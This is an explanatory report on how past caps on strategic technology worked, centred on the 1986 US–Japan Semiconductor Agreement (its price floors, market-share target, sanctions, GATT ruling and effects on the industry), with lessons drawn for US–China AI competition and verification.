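# Lessons from Managed Semiconductor Rivalry for Stable Great-Power AI Competition

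## What it means to cap a rival in a strategic technology

A technology is strategic if a state believes that controlling it will shift the state's military or economic power relative to rivals. Battleships were strategic in the 1920s, memory chips were in the 1980s, and artificial intelligence (AI) is now. A state that fears falling behind or losing its lead can spend more on its own laboratories and factories. It can also try to cap its rival. A cap is an agreed or imposed limit on how much of the technology the rival may hold, sell, build or buy. The state seeking the cap often has to accept a limit on itself in exchange.

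Governments have repeatedly tried to limit rivals in strategic technologies over the past century. The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936 fixed the size of battle fleets. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies withheld advanced goods from the Soviet bloc through CoCom, their joint export-control committee. Washington and Moscow also bargained over missiles and missile defences. The 1986 US–Japan Semiconductor Agreement covered chip trade, and a 1992 US–European agreement covered aircraft subsidies. Since 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Whether Washington and Beijing could now negotiate a balance in AI, in which both are capable and neither is dominant, depends partly on why these limits held or failed.

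### Why states watch each other's position

In most trade, a country has little reason to mind if its partner gains more than it does, but relative-gains concerns are the exception. *Relative gains in the shadow of a trade war* defines them as worries about how the home state fares compared with other states, and finds them in both American parties' talk of winning, or at least not losing, against China. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal describes contests in which "winning is more important than doing well".

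The usual explanation comes from realism, the school of international relations that puts power and security first. Realists argue that no authority above states can enforce a bargain or rescue the loser, so each state must ensure its own survival. A neighbour's growing strength is therefore a threat, whatever the neighbour intends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations* traces the idea to Thucydides, who held that the growth of Athenian power frightened Sparta into war. *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) used the same reasoning against scholars who expected international institutions to make cooperation fairly easy.

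States worry in this way about only some products. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020) attributes the difference to "rivalrous externalities", effects on the contest between states that reach beyond the firm making the product. A chipmaker deciding whether to sell abroad considers its profit, but it has no particular reason to consider what the army in the buyer's country might do with the chips in ten years, so a government steps in.

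The number of rivals also affects cooperation. Snidal finds that relative gains obstruct cooperation between two states, but much less so among many. Yet agreements are easiest to negotiate between two parties. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, credit part of the success of Cold War arms control to only two superpowers having to agree. AI is currently a two-sided contest, which Segal calls bipolar in *The AI Balance of Power*. An AI agreement would need few signatories, but each would judge every clause by how much the other gained.

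### A lead and dominance

A lead becomes dominance when it is large and lasting enough for its holder to impose terms that the other side cannot resist. If a country's car engines are two years ahead of its neighbour's, it has a lead but not dominance, because the neighbour can buy or copy the engines and has no need to surrender.

AI has made the distinction more pressing because some people expect a lead in AI to turn into dominance quickly. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which a state builds a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, and uses it to shut down every other AI programme by threat or by force. How long a lead lasts matters as much as its size. Segal notes that if AI systems can speed up the development of better ones, the middle powers now trailing the two leaders may never catch up, though he adds that superintelligence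 is not certain. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes safeguards built into AI chips, warns that even the prospect of such a runaway lead could tempt a rival to strike first.

A state might accept a rival's lead and still fight to prevent the rival's dominance. But nobody can measure the point at which a lead becomes dominance, and official language blurs the distinction. In testimony to the US Senate, Chhabra (2025) recommended keeping "as large of a lead as possible" and spoke of ensuring that American frontier developers "remain dominant". A listener in Beijing could understandably treat the two phrases as one policy.

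### Four things a cap can bind

The simplest kind of cap limits how many ships, missiles or defensive sites each side may have. The limit can be the same for both sides or set as a ratio. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two missile-defence bases each, later reduced to one. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) recounts how the United States and Britain instead used a ratio in the naval treaties, limiting Japan to six tons of warships for every ten of their own.

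A cap on *market shares* limits sales rather than stockpiles. This makes it an odder promise, because a government makes it, but the sales depend on companies and customers who haven't signed it.

A third kind of cap limits *inputs*. The input may be money, as with aircraft subsidies, or a component, as with AI chips. Lamberth and Scharre find chips attractive to control because they are physical objects, and because even a leaky control can work. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, so small-scale smuggling would not supply enough.

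Finally, a cap can bind the *lag*, the distance between leader and follower in months, years or product generations. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) recalled that the United States once aimed to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" in certain key technologies. CSIS's *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag*, a column from a Washington think tank, describes the same policy as keeping adversaries several generations behind. This limit moves with the leader. Each time the leader advances, the follower may have better technology than before, so it keeps improving without catching up. Sullivan announced the end of that approach for advanced logic and memory chips, where the aim became the largest lead possible. Unlike a two-generation limit, that aim does not define what the follower may have.

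### Negotiated, agreed among suppliers, or imposed

A state can negotiate a cap with the rival itself, as in the naval and missile treaties, or agree with other suppliers to restrict the rival, as CoCom's members did. It can also impose a cap alone if it controls something the rival cannot get elsewhere, as the United States did with its chip controls of October 2022. According to Lamberth and Scharre, those controls were possible because American companies dominate the equipment used to make chips, which let Washington apply the controls even to chips made in other countries.

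Negotiated and imposed caps differ in what the capped state owes. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that the legal status of an arms control agreement has little effect on whether it succeeds. Reciprocity keeps states in line, because each fears that the other will answer a violation in kind. A state that negotiated a cap received something in return and can lose it by cheating. If the cap was imposed, the state promised nothing, so it breaks no promise by evading the limit or building a domestic substitute. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, calls the American approach "technological containment", a term that implies an imposed limit rather than a negotiated one.

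In practice the routes overlap. A supplier with competitors needs their cooperation for its controls to work, and a weaker state may sign a "negotiated" limit because the alternative is worse.

### "Capable but not dominant", read two ways

Capping a rival in a strategic technology means letting it keep strong capability but not a decisive lead. The cap can be mutual, so that neither side may dominate. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) comes close to this version when it proposes "balance of power guarantees", assurances that AI development will not significantly alter the balance among a set of major states. The cap can also be one-sided, so that the leader limits only the follower and stays ahead. The old American policy of staying a couple of generations ahead fits this second version. The policy that replaced it, which seeks a lead "as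 large as possible", fits neither version because it leaves the follower no guaranteed minimum capability.

A single text can have both meanings. Suppose two countries, Arvia and Bresna, compete in computing. Arvia runs 100 large computing halls and Bresna runs 60. They sign a ten-year treaty that limits each country to its current number of halls, and inspectors count the halls every spring.

The ministers of Bresna and Arvia give their parliaments different but truthful arguments for the treaty. Bresna's minister says that Arvia had planned to double its halls to 200 within five years, which would have let it dictate terms. The minister adds that 60 halls are enough to keep Bresna safe and prosperous, and that neither country will dominate the other. Arvia's minister says that Bresna had been building faster and would have caught up in six years, but that the treaty limits it to three-fifths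 of Arvia's total for a decade.

Then, in the fourth year, Bresna's engineers find a way to get twice the work out of each hall. Its 60 halls now do what 120 used to do, which is more than Arvia's 100 can do until Arvia learns the same method. Bresna's government considers the treaty intact, but Arvia's believes it no longer serves its only purpose.

*The Purposes of Arms Control* calls these two outlooks "stability", which seeks to limit dangerous weapons whoever owns them, and "advantage", which seeks to limit dangerous owners. It also shows that both can exist within one government. In the Nixon administration, diplomats wanted the ABM Treaty because they thought missile defences were destabilising. Defence officials came to accept it because Congress would not pay for a large American system, and a treaty would at least hold the Soviets to the same level while American research continued.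 The article calls the result a "creative misunderstanding". Such ambiguity can get a treaty signed, but it causes trouble when circumstances force the parties to say what they thought the treaty was for.

### How limits come under strain

Bresna's engineers practiced *substitution*, which means moving effort from what a cap limits to what it leaves free. Substitution doesn't have to involve cheating. Lamberth and Scharre recount that states had outlawed poison gas released from projectiles before the First World War, so Germany's first large chlorine attack, at Ypres, used canisters and was technically allowable. A doubling of output per hall is also plausible. Lamberth and Scharre report that between 2012 and 2021 the computing needed to reach a given score on one standard image-recognition test halved every nine months. Sometimes a signatory wants substitution, because a state that expects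 to win on quality has good reason to cap numbers.

*Breakout* is a rapid move past the limit, openly or in secret, before the other side can respond. The risk depends on how much time the other side has. If Bresna would need three years to build 40 extra halls and Arvia would notice within six months, Arvia has two and a half years to protest or to build its own. If Bresna has the parts in a warehouse and needs only six weeks, the annual count of halls is nearly useless, even though Bresna is still within the limit.

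*Verification* is how each side checks that the other is keeping to the limit. It may involve inspectors, or satellites and spies; Lamberth and Scharre note that the ABM Treaty relied on each state's own intelligence. Negotiators often choose what to cap based on what they can observe. Several Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missile, although the actual worry was nuclear warheads, because missiles are easier to observe than the warheads inside them. Software is even harder to verify, since a state can update it after the inspectors have gone home. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Lamberth and Scharre quote, point out that the openness needed to prove compliance may also expose weaknesses that the other side could exploit.

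The *commitment problem* would remain even if the inspectors saw everything. It arises when a bargain that both sides would prefer fails because one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it after growing stronger. Even if inspectors count every hall Bresna has today, Arvia cannot know what Bresna will demand in the eleventh year, when the treaty has lapsed and Bresna is the larger power. *Rationalist explanations for war* treats this as one of only two reasons why rational states would fight when a settlement would leave both better off. The other is that states have private information about their strength and resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it.

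The two problems may be more closely linked than they look. In *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, Kocher reports an argument by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro that dangerous shifts of power almost always come from a decision to build something, and that building takes time. If rivals can watch the work from the start, they can threaten to act before it shifts the balance of power, and the builder will not begin. On this view, secrecy causes much of the danger, and so does mere suspicion, as when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over a weapons programme that did not exist. The argument assumes that new power arrives slowly and visibly, which people who expect AI to accelerate its own development in effect deny.

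A state can also try to make its promise believable by giving up the means of breaking it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines how a leading AI power might do this, cites the United States' decision to shape its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war.

### What to ask of each case

Judging a past cap starts with what it limited and how much the parties valued it. Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable, so a lasting cap on something of little value is weak evidence that a cap on AI would last.

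*The Purposes of Arms Control* suggests four reasons why the weaker side may have accepted a cap. The other side may have tricked it. Its leader may have needed a success at home. It may have won a different advantage in return, as Japan did when the United States agreed not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific. Or it may have expected its position to improve, in which case the deal was temporary from the start, whatever its terms.

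How did each side check compliance, and could it have detected a breakout in time to respond? How long did the limit last, and did the leader leave first because its advantage was shrinking, or the follower because it no longer needed the deal? What did the two sides work on instead while the limit lasted?

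## The US–Japan Semiconductor Agreement: terms and enforcement

Under the US–Japan Semiconductor Agreement of 1986, Japan agreed to stop its companies from selling chips in the United States below a calculated fair price, and to help foreign companies win a larger share of the Japanese market. In return, the United States suspended two anti-dumping cases and set aside a threat of sanctions. The agreement worked through prices and market shares, and set no limit on how many chips Japan could make. Within two months of the signing, the American industry was complaining that Japan had broken the agreement.

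### Japan's rise in memory chips

The dispute centred on DRAM, the standard memory chip in computers. *Trade Policies and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin 1996) gives the most detailed account. Irwin, an economist who served on the staff of the White House Council of Economic Advisers in 1986–87, is critical of the deal. By his figures, the American share of the world DRAM market fell from 70 percent in 1978 to 20 percent in 1986, while Japan's rose from under 30 percent to 75 percent.

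DRAM suited newcomers because the design was fairly simple and buyers could swap one company's chips for another's. Success therefore depended on quality and on the capacity to make chips in bulk. Japanese companies put about 28 percent of their sales into plant and equipment between 1978 and 1985, compared with 16 percent for American companies. Many of the Japanese companies were large electronics groups backed by a bank. They kept building factories during recessions, when smaller American firms cut back, so they had the capacity to meet demand when it recovered. The Japanese government also helped modestly, with $200 million over four years for joint research.

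Demand collapsed in 1985. The price of a 64K DRAM, which stores about 64,000 bits, dropped from about $3.00 in early 1984 to $0.75 by the middle of 1985. The newer 256K chip fell from $31 to $3. American companies that sold chips on the open market went from pre-tax profits of over 14 percent of sales in 1984 to losses of almost 10 percent in 1985. Intel, AMD, Motorola and National Semiconductor gave up DRAM, and Mostek went bankrupt. Among American companies, only Texas Instruments and Micron, a small company in Idaho, still made DRAM for sale to others.

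Japanese competition explains only part of this. A federal working group cited by Irwin attributed three-quarters of the American companies' lost revenue in 1985 to weak demand and a quarter to lost market share. Japanese companies lost money as well. But American officials also had a strategic worry. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, some experts thought that mass production of certain chips, known as "technology drivers", kept the rest of the industry competitive, and that if the country lost that production, it could eventually lose its whole microelectronics industry.

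### Four cases in six months

On 14 June 1985 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represented American chipmakers, filed a petition under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. Section 301 allows the US government to retaliate against unfair foreign trade practices. The SIA's evidence was circumstantial. American companies held 83 percent of their home market and 55 percent of Europe's, but only 11 percent of Japan's. Their share in Japan had stayed near 10 percent for a decade, even though Japan had lifted its formal import restrictions in 1975.

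Irwin reports that government economists found the petition's argument unpersuasive. The petition identified no current Japanese measure that kept foreign chips out. Foreign companies' share of the market also depended on how one defined the market. Their share was already nearly 20 percent if one excluded the chips that Japanese electronics companies made for their own use.

The anti-dumping cases were more dangerous for Japan because they led to duties almost automatically. Dumping means selling abroad below the home price or below the cost of production. Micron filed a case on 64K DRAMs on 24 June. Intel, AMD and National Semiconductor followed on 30 September with one on EPROMs, memory chips that users can erase and reprogram. On 6 December the Commerce Department opened a case on DRAMs of 256K and above without waiting for a company to complain. Clyde Prestowitz, the department official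 who proposed the case, wrote that Washington needed "shock treatment" to gain bargaining power.

The Commerce Department found that Japanese companies were selling 64K DRAMs about 21 percent below fair value on average. Its preliminary figures were about 40 percent for larger DRAMs and 188 percent for one company's EPROMs. These figures did not prove that the companies were losing money, because "fair value" included a required profit. The International Trade Commission, which decides whether imports have injured an American industry, voted four to two that the 64K imports had. The two dissenting members saw an ordinary downturn, and one of them pointed out that Japan's share of American DRAM consumption had fallen from 29.3 percent in 1983 to 13.5 percent in 1985.

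### Why Japan accepted

Commerce's final rulings on the other two cases were due on 30 July and 1 August 1986, and heavy duties were almost certain without a deal. In May the House of Representatives had voted 408 to 5 to recommend retaliation if the market-access talks failed. In late June the deputy US Trade Representative told the Japanese that the cabinet was ready to retaliate, which Irwin calls a highly credible bluff.

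Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) first offered a price floor only on shipments to the United States. The SIA refused, because cheap Japanese chips would still have flooded other markets, where American chipmakers sold and rivals of American computer makers bought. MITI also offered to guarantee American suppliers 20 percent of the purchases of Japan's five largest chip users. The SIA calculated that this would bring its members' share of the whole Japanese market to only about 13 percent, and refused again. SIA representatives often sat in a room next to the negotiations to advise on which terms were acceptable. The two sides reached agreement shortly before midnight on 30 July, and in Irwin's judgement Japan "largely capitulated".

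Japan's dependence on the American market made the threat of retaliation under Section 301 serious. The United States imported $81.9 billion of Japanese goods in 1986 (Bown 2020, *How the United States marched the semiconductor industry into its trade war*). Retaliation could fall on any of them, so a dispute over chips put makers of televisions and power tools at risk.

Japan also relied on the United States for its defence, which gave it a reason to avoid a lasting breach. It is hard to establish how much this influenced Japan's decisions. Irwin attributes the pressure on Japan to duties, tariffs and Congress, and treats the alliance mainly as a reason for Washington to be lenient. The State Department and the National Security Council had long resisted action against Japan, and a faction in the Pentagon wanted cheap chips from a key ally. The Institute of Geoeconomics' *Looking back 20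 years to learn lessons from the U.S.-Japan chip war* likewise argues that the alliance limited American fears. Japan could accept a limit on its chip industry without expecting the United States to use the advantage against it militarily.

MITI had its own reasons to settle. The agreement gave it grounds to coordinate production cuts, which could raise prices for an industry that was losing money. The companies were less pleased, and their trade association felt that MITI had abandoned it. This may explain why some companies later ignored the ministry's instructions.

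### What the two governments signed

The governments exchanged notes on 2 September 1986. The main text, the *Arrangement Concerning Trade in Semiconductor Products* (1986), ran for five years, to 31 July 1991. There were also separate agreements between the Commerce Department and individual Japanese companies, and a confidential letter.

The Commerce Department suspended its dumping cases on EPROMs and on DRAMs of 256K and above. In exchange, the Japanese companies agreed to report their costs and American sales, and not to sell in the United States below a "fair market value" that Commerce would calculate for each company every quarter. The case on 64K DRAMs had already ended in a finding of injury and was not part of the agreement.

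MITI would collect cost and price data on other chips bound for the United States, including microprocessors and another type of memory chip. If Washington suspected sales below fair value, it could demand consultations lasting no more than 14 days. Japan promised to "take appropriate actions" to prevent such exports. The United States kept the right to open new dumping cases.

The agreement's wording on prices in third countries was weaker. Japan would "monitor, as appropriate" the costs and prices of chips exported there "in order to prevent dumping", but it did not explicitly promise to act on what it found. Reagan nevertheless said when he announced the agreement that it would help prevent dumping in third countries (Reagan Library, 1986).

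To widen access to Japan's market, MITI would "impress upon" Japanese companies the need to use more foreign chips and set up an organisation to help foreign sellers. The public text set no numerical target.

Another clause came closer to limiting production. In it, both governments declared "every intention to refrain" from policies that stimulated "inordinate increases" in chipmaking capacity. They did not define "inordinate", and private companies remained free to invest.

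### How a fair market value worked

The Arrangement's appendix explains how companies were to report costs to MITI. A company first calculates its manufacturing cost per chip, including materials, labour, depreciation and idle time on the production line. It then adds general expenses, such as selling, interest and research, of at least 10 percent of that cost, and a profit of 8 percent of the sum of the two. Irwin mentions the same 8 percent minimum in Commerce's own calculations.

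Suppose Company A makes a tray of chips for $100, and Company B, with older machines, makes the same tray for $150. Both have general expenses at the 10 percent minimum. Of Company A's $100, $80 is the fixed cost of its factory and $20 is materials. If its orders fall by half, the factory cost per tray doubles to $160, and the manufacturing cost rises to $180.

| | Manufacturing cost | General expenses | Profit | Lowest fair price |
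|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, full output | $100 | $10 | $8.80 | $118.80 |
| Company B, full output | $150 | $15 | $13.20 | $178.20 |
| Company A, half output | $180 | $18 | $15.84 | $213.84 |

Setting the value company by company preserved some competition, since A could still undercut B by a third. But A's minimum price rises in a slump, when customers are scarce. Without the rule, A would gain from selling extra trays at any price above the $20 of materials. Chipmakers had always cut prices this way in recessions, and the formula treated this as dumping.

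Minimum prices based on an earlier quarter's costs also soon became too high, because chip costs fall quickly as factories gain experience. Commerce used old production data for the first minimum prices, issued in August 1986, and by late September the American price of a 256K DRAM had almost doubled. After computer makers protested, the SIA gave Commerce better data, and the next quarter's minimum prices were lower.

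### Twenty percent: promise or hope

The public text omitted the market-share figure that appeared in the confidential letter. In *The U.S.-Japan Agreement of 1986 on Semiconductor Products, Side Letter* (1986), Japan "recognizes the U.S. semiconductor industry's expectation" that foreign companies' sales would reach "at least slightly above 20 percent of the Japanese market in five years". Japan also "considers that this can be realized and welcomes its realization".

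The Japanese government could fairly call the figure in the letter a hope. The letter described it as the American industry's expectation, and said that meeting it would depend on competition, the sellers' own efforts, the choices of Japanese buyers and both governments. No clause provided a penalty for missing it.

Washington treated the 20 percent market share as a promise. The US Trade Representative, Clayton Yeutter, had asked for that figure at a meeting in Tokyo on 28 May 1986, so both sides knew where it came from. The Americans reasoned that if Japan thought the figure attainable and agreed to work towards it, a share that did not move showed that Japan was not trying.

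Keeping the letter secret had let both governments deny that they were dividing up a market, but Irwin notes that the secrecy then favoured Japan. Washington held Tokyo to the letter but could not produce it in public, so Tokyo could deny having made any commitment. Yeutter's office withheld the letter even from other American agencies, although the *Financial Times* had printed part of it before the deal was complete.

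### Enforcement and the tariffs of 1987

MITI now had to raise export prices but had no legal power to set them, so it tried to reduce supply. Each quarter it published a demand forecast and urged companies to keep production in line with it. It also checked prices through the export-licence system that Japan ran for CoCom, the Cold War export-control committee. In January 1987 MITI lowered the licensing threshold from ¥1 million to ¥50,000 per shipment. Applications almost doubled, and some licences took months.

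At first, traders evaded these measures. Chips remained cheaper in Asia than in the United States, and traders reportedly flew them to Canada or Mexico and drove them over the border. Irwin repeats an estimate that a car boot held about 25,000 chips, so a price gap of $2 could save a buyer more than $40,000 a trip. The Japanese arm of Texas Instruments, an American company, was reportedly among the least cooperative in cutting output.

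In February 1987 MITI advised companies to cut output by 10 percent. The SIA accused the ministry of creating "artificial shortages", though MITI had no other obvious way to deliver the higher prices the SIA had demanded. Prestowitz, who had pushed for the cases, conceded that the agreement amounted to asking Japan for "a government-led cartel".

By then American officials had lost patience. The foreign share of Japan's market was 8.6 percent in the second half of 1986, almost unchanged since the spring. In late January the administration gave Japan 60 days to show that it was complying. In March the Central Intelligence Agency lured sales agents of Oki Electric, a Japanese chipmaker, into selling DRAMs in Hong Kong below fair value, and American officials showed the invoices to the Japanese negotiators.

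On 17 April 1987 Reagan imposed 100 percent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese imports, including computers, televisions and power tools. It was the first American retaliation of this kind against Japan since the Second World War. The administration attributed $135 million of the total to dumping in third countries and $165 million to the lack of progress on market share. The goods made up less than 0.4 percent of American imports from Japan, by Bown's calculation, so the tariffs worked mainly as a warning.

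The sanctions worked on prices. Japanese companies began to follow MITI's instructions, and some MITI officials were reportedly glad to have the threat of sanctions to back them up. Washington lifted the dumping portion of the sanctions in two steps, $51 million in June and the remaining $84 million in November, but kept the market-share portion for four years. MITI could delay export licences, but it had no comparable way to influence which supplier a Japanese engineer chose.

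### The European complaint

The European Economic Community objected to the agreement in October 1986. Its companies bought Japanese chips and had not agreed to pay more for them, and it suspected that the 20 percent target would favour American sellers. It brought a complaint against Japan under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the world trade rules that preceded the World Trade Organization. The GATT panel's report, *Japan – Trade in Semi-Conductors*, appeared in March 1988.

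GATT's Article XI forbids governments from restricting exports by means other than duties, taxes or charges. Japan argued that it had restricted nothing, since MITI only made requests and companies cut their exports in their own interest. The panel tested whether companies had sufficient incentives to comply with such requests and whether the restraint essentially depended on government action. It found that both were true and concluded that MITI's system differed from formal export controls only in form. It also found that the licence delays, which lasted up to three months, broke Article XI.

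Some of the strongest evidence against Japan in the GATT case came from a paper its own government had submitted in April 1987 to convince the United States that it was complying with the agreement. The paper, which the GATT panel quoted, described how Japan had used "administrative guidance to achieve production cut-backs" and tightened export licensing.

The complaint about market access failed. The panel found no evidence that Japan favoured American chips, and noted that sales from other foreign sources had grown faster than American sales. The United States told the panel that it had no secret understanding on preferential access for American companies. This statement was consistent with the side letter, which referred to foreign companies in general.

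The GATT ruling left MITI with incompatible obligations to Washington and to Europe. One of its officials told the Los Angeles Times that a solution acceptable to both was almost impossible (*Japan, U.S. to Discuss GATT Chip Ruling*). In March 1989 Japan announced that it would collect prices on chips sold to third countries only after they had been exported (Raghavan 1989, *Japan Modifies Microchip Export Monitoring*). It could still detect dumping but could no longer block the shipments. The two governments had tried to manage prices in other countries' markets, and other states had the legal means to object.

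### Renewal in 1991 and expiry in 1996

American computer makers also wanted the price rules gone, because they were paying more for memory. In 1989 the heads of IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem founded a lobby group to rival the SIA. The US Trade Representative told the two groups to settle their differences, and in October 1990 they proposed dropping the fair market values but keeping the 20 percent target.

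The new five-year agreement, reached on 4 June 1991, followed that plan. Japan agreed to move the 20 percent figure from the letter into the public text, with a new deadline at the end of 1992, and the United States removed the last $165 million of sanctions. Bown links their removal to Japan's nearing the target, but Irwin puts the foreign share at only 13.4 percent in early 1991 and describes an exchange in which Japan accepted the published number and the United States lifted the sanctions. The governments added that the figure was "neither a guarantee, a ceiling, nor a floor".

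The foreign share of Japan's semiconductor market reached 20.2 percent in the last quarter of 1992, then slipped to nearly 18 percent in mid-1993. The new US Trade Representative, Mickey Kantor, requested "emergency" consultations. A MITI official told the *Wall Street Journal* that American complaints were convincing Japan never to negotiate such an arrangement again.

As the second term ran out, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in *The Japan-U.S. Semiconductor Arrengement* that the agreement had "completed its role" and needed no renewal. By then the foreign share had passed 29 percent, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Let the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement Expire*, which credited cooperation between private companies more than the agreement. The agreement expired on 31 July 1996, according to the encyclopedia entry *1986 U.S.–Japan Semiconductor Agreement*.

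## What the Semiconductor Agreement did to the chip industry

The agreement raised memory-chip prices within about a year and, more slowly, helped raise foreign companies' share of Japan's market. It did little to bring American companies back into DRAM. Japan's share of world chip sales kept growing until the late 1980s. The agreement was one of several causes of its later decline, and probably not the largest.

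### The foreign share of Japan's market

| Period | Foreign share of Japan's chip market |
|---|---|
| Second quarter of 1986 | 8.5% |
| First quarter of 1987 | 9.0% |
| Third quarter of 1989 | 13.6% |
| Fourth quarter of 1990 | 13.2% |
| First quarter of 1991 | 13.4% |
| Fourth quarter of 1992 | 20.2% |
| Mid-1993 | nearly 18% |
| Mid-1996 | over 29% |

Most of these figures come from Irwin. The figure for late 1990 is the American count. MITI put the foreign share in that quarter at 19 percent, according to Tech Monitor, a technology news service. Japan was therefore a third short of the target by the American count but had almost met it by MITI's. The Americans used sales reported by chipmakers, while MITI asked chip users and included the chips that IBM made for machines that IBM Japan built and sold. The 1986 side letter had not specified which chips to include.

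The agreement probably increased foreign chip sales in Japan. Shortly before the 1991 renewal, Tech Monitor reported that the Japanese side privately accepted this, though it opposed an extension. MITI surveyed companies about their purchasing plans, which put pressure on them to buy foreign chips. A centre to help foreign suppliers opened in 1987, and a committee of Japanese chip users followed in 1988, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan.

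The jump in late 1992 is harder to explain. Tech Monitor attributed it at the time to a slump in demand for the ordinary chips in consumer goods, while demand for American microprocessors held up. Irwin agrees that Japan's weak economy helped, but finds little evidence in the detailed sales figures that buyers had simply moved to products in which Americans were strong. According to Parsons (1999) in *Stylized Facts of Firm-Level Investment Behavior in the Semiconductor Industry*, the economist Kenneth Flamm similarly found that most of the foreign gain was real market penetration.

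### Higher memory prices

Memory chips usually get much cheaper in the years after their introduction, but the price of a 256K DRAM rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988. Computer makers were expanding quickly and needed more memory, while MITI's production cuts had begun to limit how much new capacity chip companies built, so supply could not catch up.

A cartel is normally hard to sustain, because each member can gain by selling a little more than its share. MITI's output forecasts and export licences, backed by the American sanctions, helped Japanese companies resist that temptation. Irwin thinks the companies may then have learned to restrain themselves. MITI intervened less from 1989, yet American DRAM prices stayed well above estimates of the official minimum. If the official minimum alone had kept prices high, they should have fallen towards it.

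Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, estimated the size of the agreement's effect using quarterly shipments by DRAM makers in the United States, Japan, Europe and South Korea from 1974 to 1992. They could compare the periods before and after the agreement because companies were making three generations of DRAM in both. From the third quarter of 1987, after the American sanctions, the agreement had roughly the same effect on 64K and 256K chips as a 25 percent rise in Japanese production costs. The effect on the 1M chip, which had only just entered production, was much smaller.

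Unlike a real rise in costs, the agreement made Japanese companies richer. Market analysts cited by Flamm estimated that these companies made $1.2 billion in profit on 1M DRAMs alone in 1988. Irwin cites a rough calculation by Gary Hufbauer and Kimberly Elliott that American chip buyers lost about $1.2 billion, while American chipmakers gained $260 million and foreign chipmakers $835 million. If Washington had imposed dumping duties instead, the US Treasury would have collected some of the money that went to Japanese companies.

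Among American chipmakers, the gains in DRAM went mainly to Texas Instruments and Micron, the two that still made it for sale. DRAM provided as much as 60 percent of Texas Instruments' profits in 1988, according to analysts cited by the economist Laura Tyson, and Micron's sales rose sixfold between 1986 and 1988.

Computer makers were more exposed than a few years earlier because chips made up 15 percent of the value of their industry's output in 1986, up from 6.4 percent in 1982. Buyers also complained that Japanese suppliers would not sell them enough, and some hinted that this was retribution. Irwin thinks the suppliers were more likely serving their oldest customers first. Arthur Denzau roughly estimated that the agreement eliminated one job in computer manufacturing for each job it saved in DRAM.

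Despite high prices, an American attempt to return to DRAM failed. In June 1989 companies including Intel, AMD and Hewlett-Packard each put up $50,000 to plan a joint manufacturer, U.S. Memories. Members would have had to buy some of its output. Apple and Sun Microsystems would not commit to future purchases, other companies offered too little support, and the project collapsed in January 1990.

### Why EPROM prices did not jump

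EPROMs, a type of reprogrammable memory chip, also had minimum prices, but their prices did not surge comparably in 1988. Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments and National Semiconductor had stayed in that market, and Japanese companies held a much smaller share of it. If Japanese suppliers had cut output, customers could have bought from Intel.

The comparison is imperfect because the two chips had different uses and DRAM demand was rising with computer sales. Still, it suggests that minimum prices hurt buyers most where Japanese companies already dominated. In DRAM, the minimum prices made that dominance more profitable, although American negotiators had wanted to weaken it.

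### The opening for Korean companies

Samsung decided in 1983 to enter DRAM, using technology licensed from Micron. Korean companies spent nearly $1.2 billion entering the chip market in 1984 and 1985, according to Langlois and Steinmueller (1999), and arrived in the middle of the slump. In 1986 they made only about 1.2 percent of the world's integrated circuits.

South Korean chipmakers had fairly modern factories ready when Japan restricted its exports. MITI had no authority over Samsung, Hyundai or Goldstar, so they could sell at the higher price without accepting any of the limits. Bown estimates that South Korea's share of American chip imports rose from roughly 8 percent in 1988 to 15 percent in 1989, although a change in customs categories between those years makes the comparison uncertain. By the mid-1990s Samsung had overtaken Toshiba as the largest DRAM producer.

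The agreement probably accelerated this rise but did not start it. Samsung had made its decision three years before the agreement, and the Korean companies kept investing through a recession when there was no sign of high prices.

In April 1992 Micron filed a dumping case against the Korean companies. The preliminary dumping margin for Samsung, based on Micron's own information, was 87.4 percent. The Korean government and industry offered an agreement like Japan's, with price monitoring and measurable increases in American chip sales. Micron opposed the offer, and the Commerce Department did not pursue it. After the Korean companies supplied their cost data, Samsung's margin fell to 0.74 percent.

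### Did losing DRAM endanger the rest of the industry?

The American fear of losing "technology drivers" such as DRAM depended on learning by doing, the fall in costs that comes from experience. As many as 90 percent of the chips from a new production line may be faulty, but with practice the rate can drop below 10 percent. If experience with one chip also made the next one cheaper to produce, an early lead could become permanent.

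Earlier studies usually assumed that the cost of a chip fell by 28 percent each time a company's total output doubled. Richard Baldwin and Paul Krugman used that figure in a 1988 simulation of trade in 16K DRAMs. Irwin and Klenow traced the 28 percent figure to industry-wide price averages from 1964 to 1975. Using company data, they estimated a fall of about 20 percent. At that rate, a chip that costs $10 when a company has made one million costs $8 after two million and $6.40 after four million.

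More importantly, Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of DRAM substantially helped companies make the next in only two of seven cases. Around the time of the 64K chip, seven companies entered the market without having made its predecessor, while five experienced ones left. Companies learned only about a third as much from each other as from their own production, and they learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones. Japanese companies learned no faster than others. A later econometric study, *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, found still smaller learning effects after accounting for companies making several generations at once.

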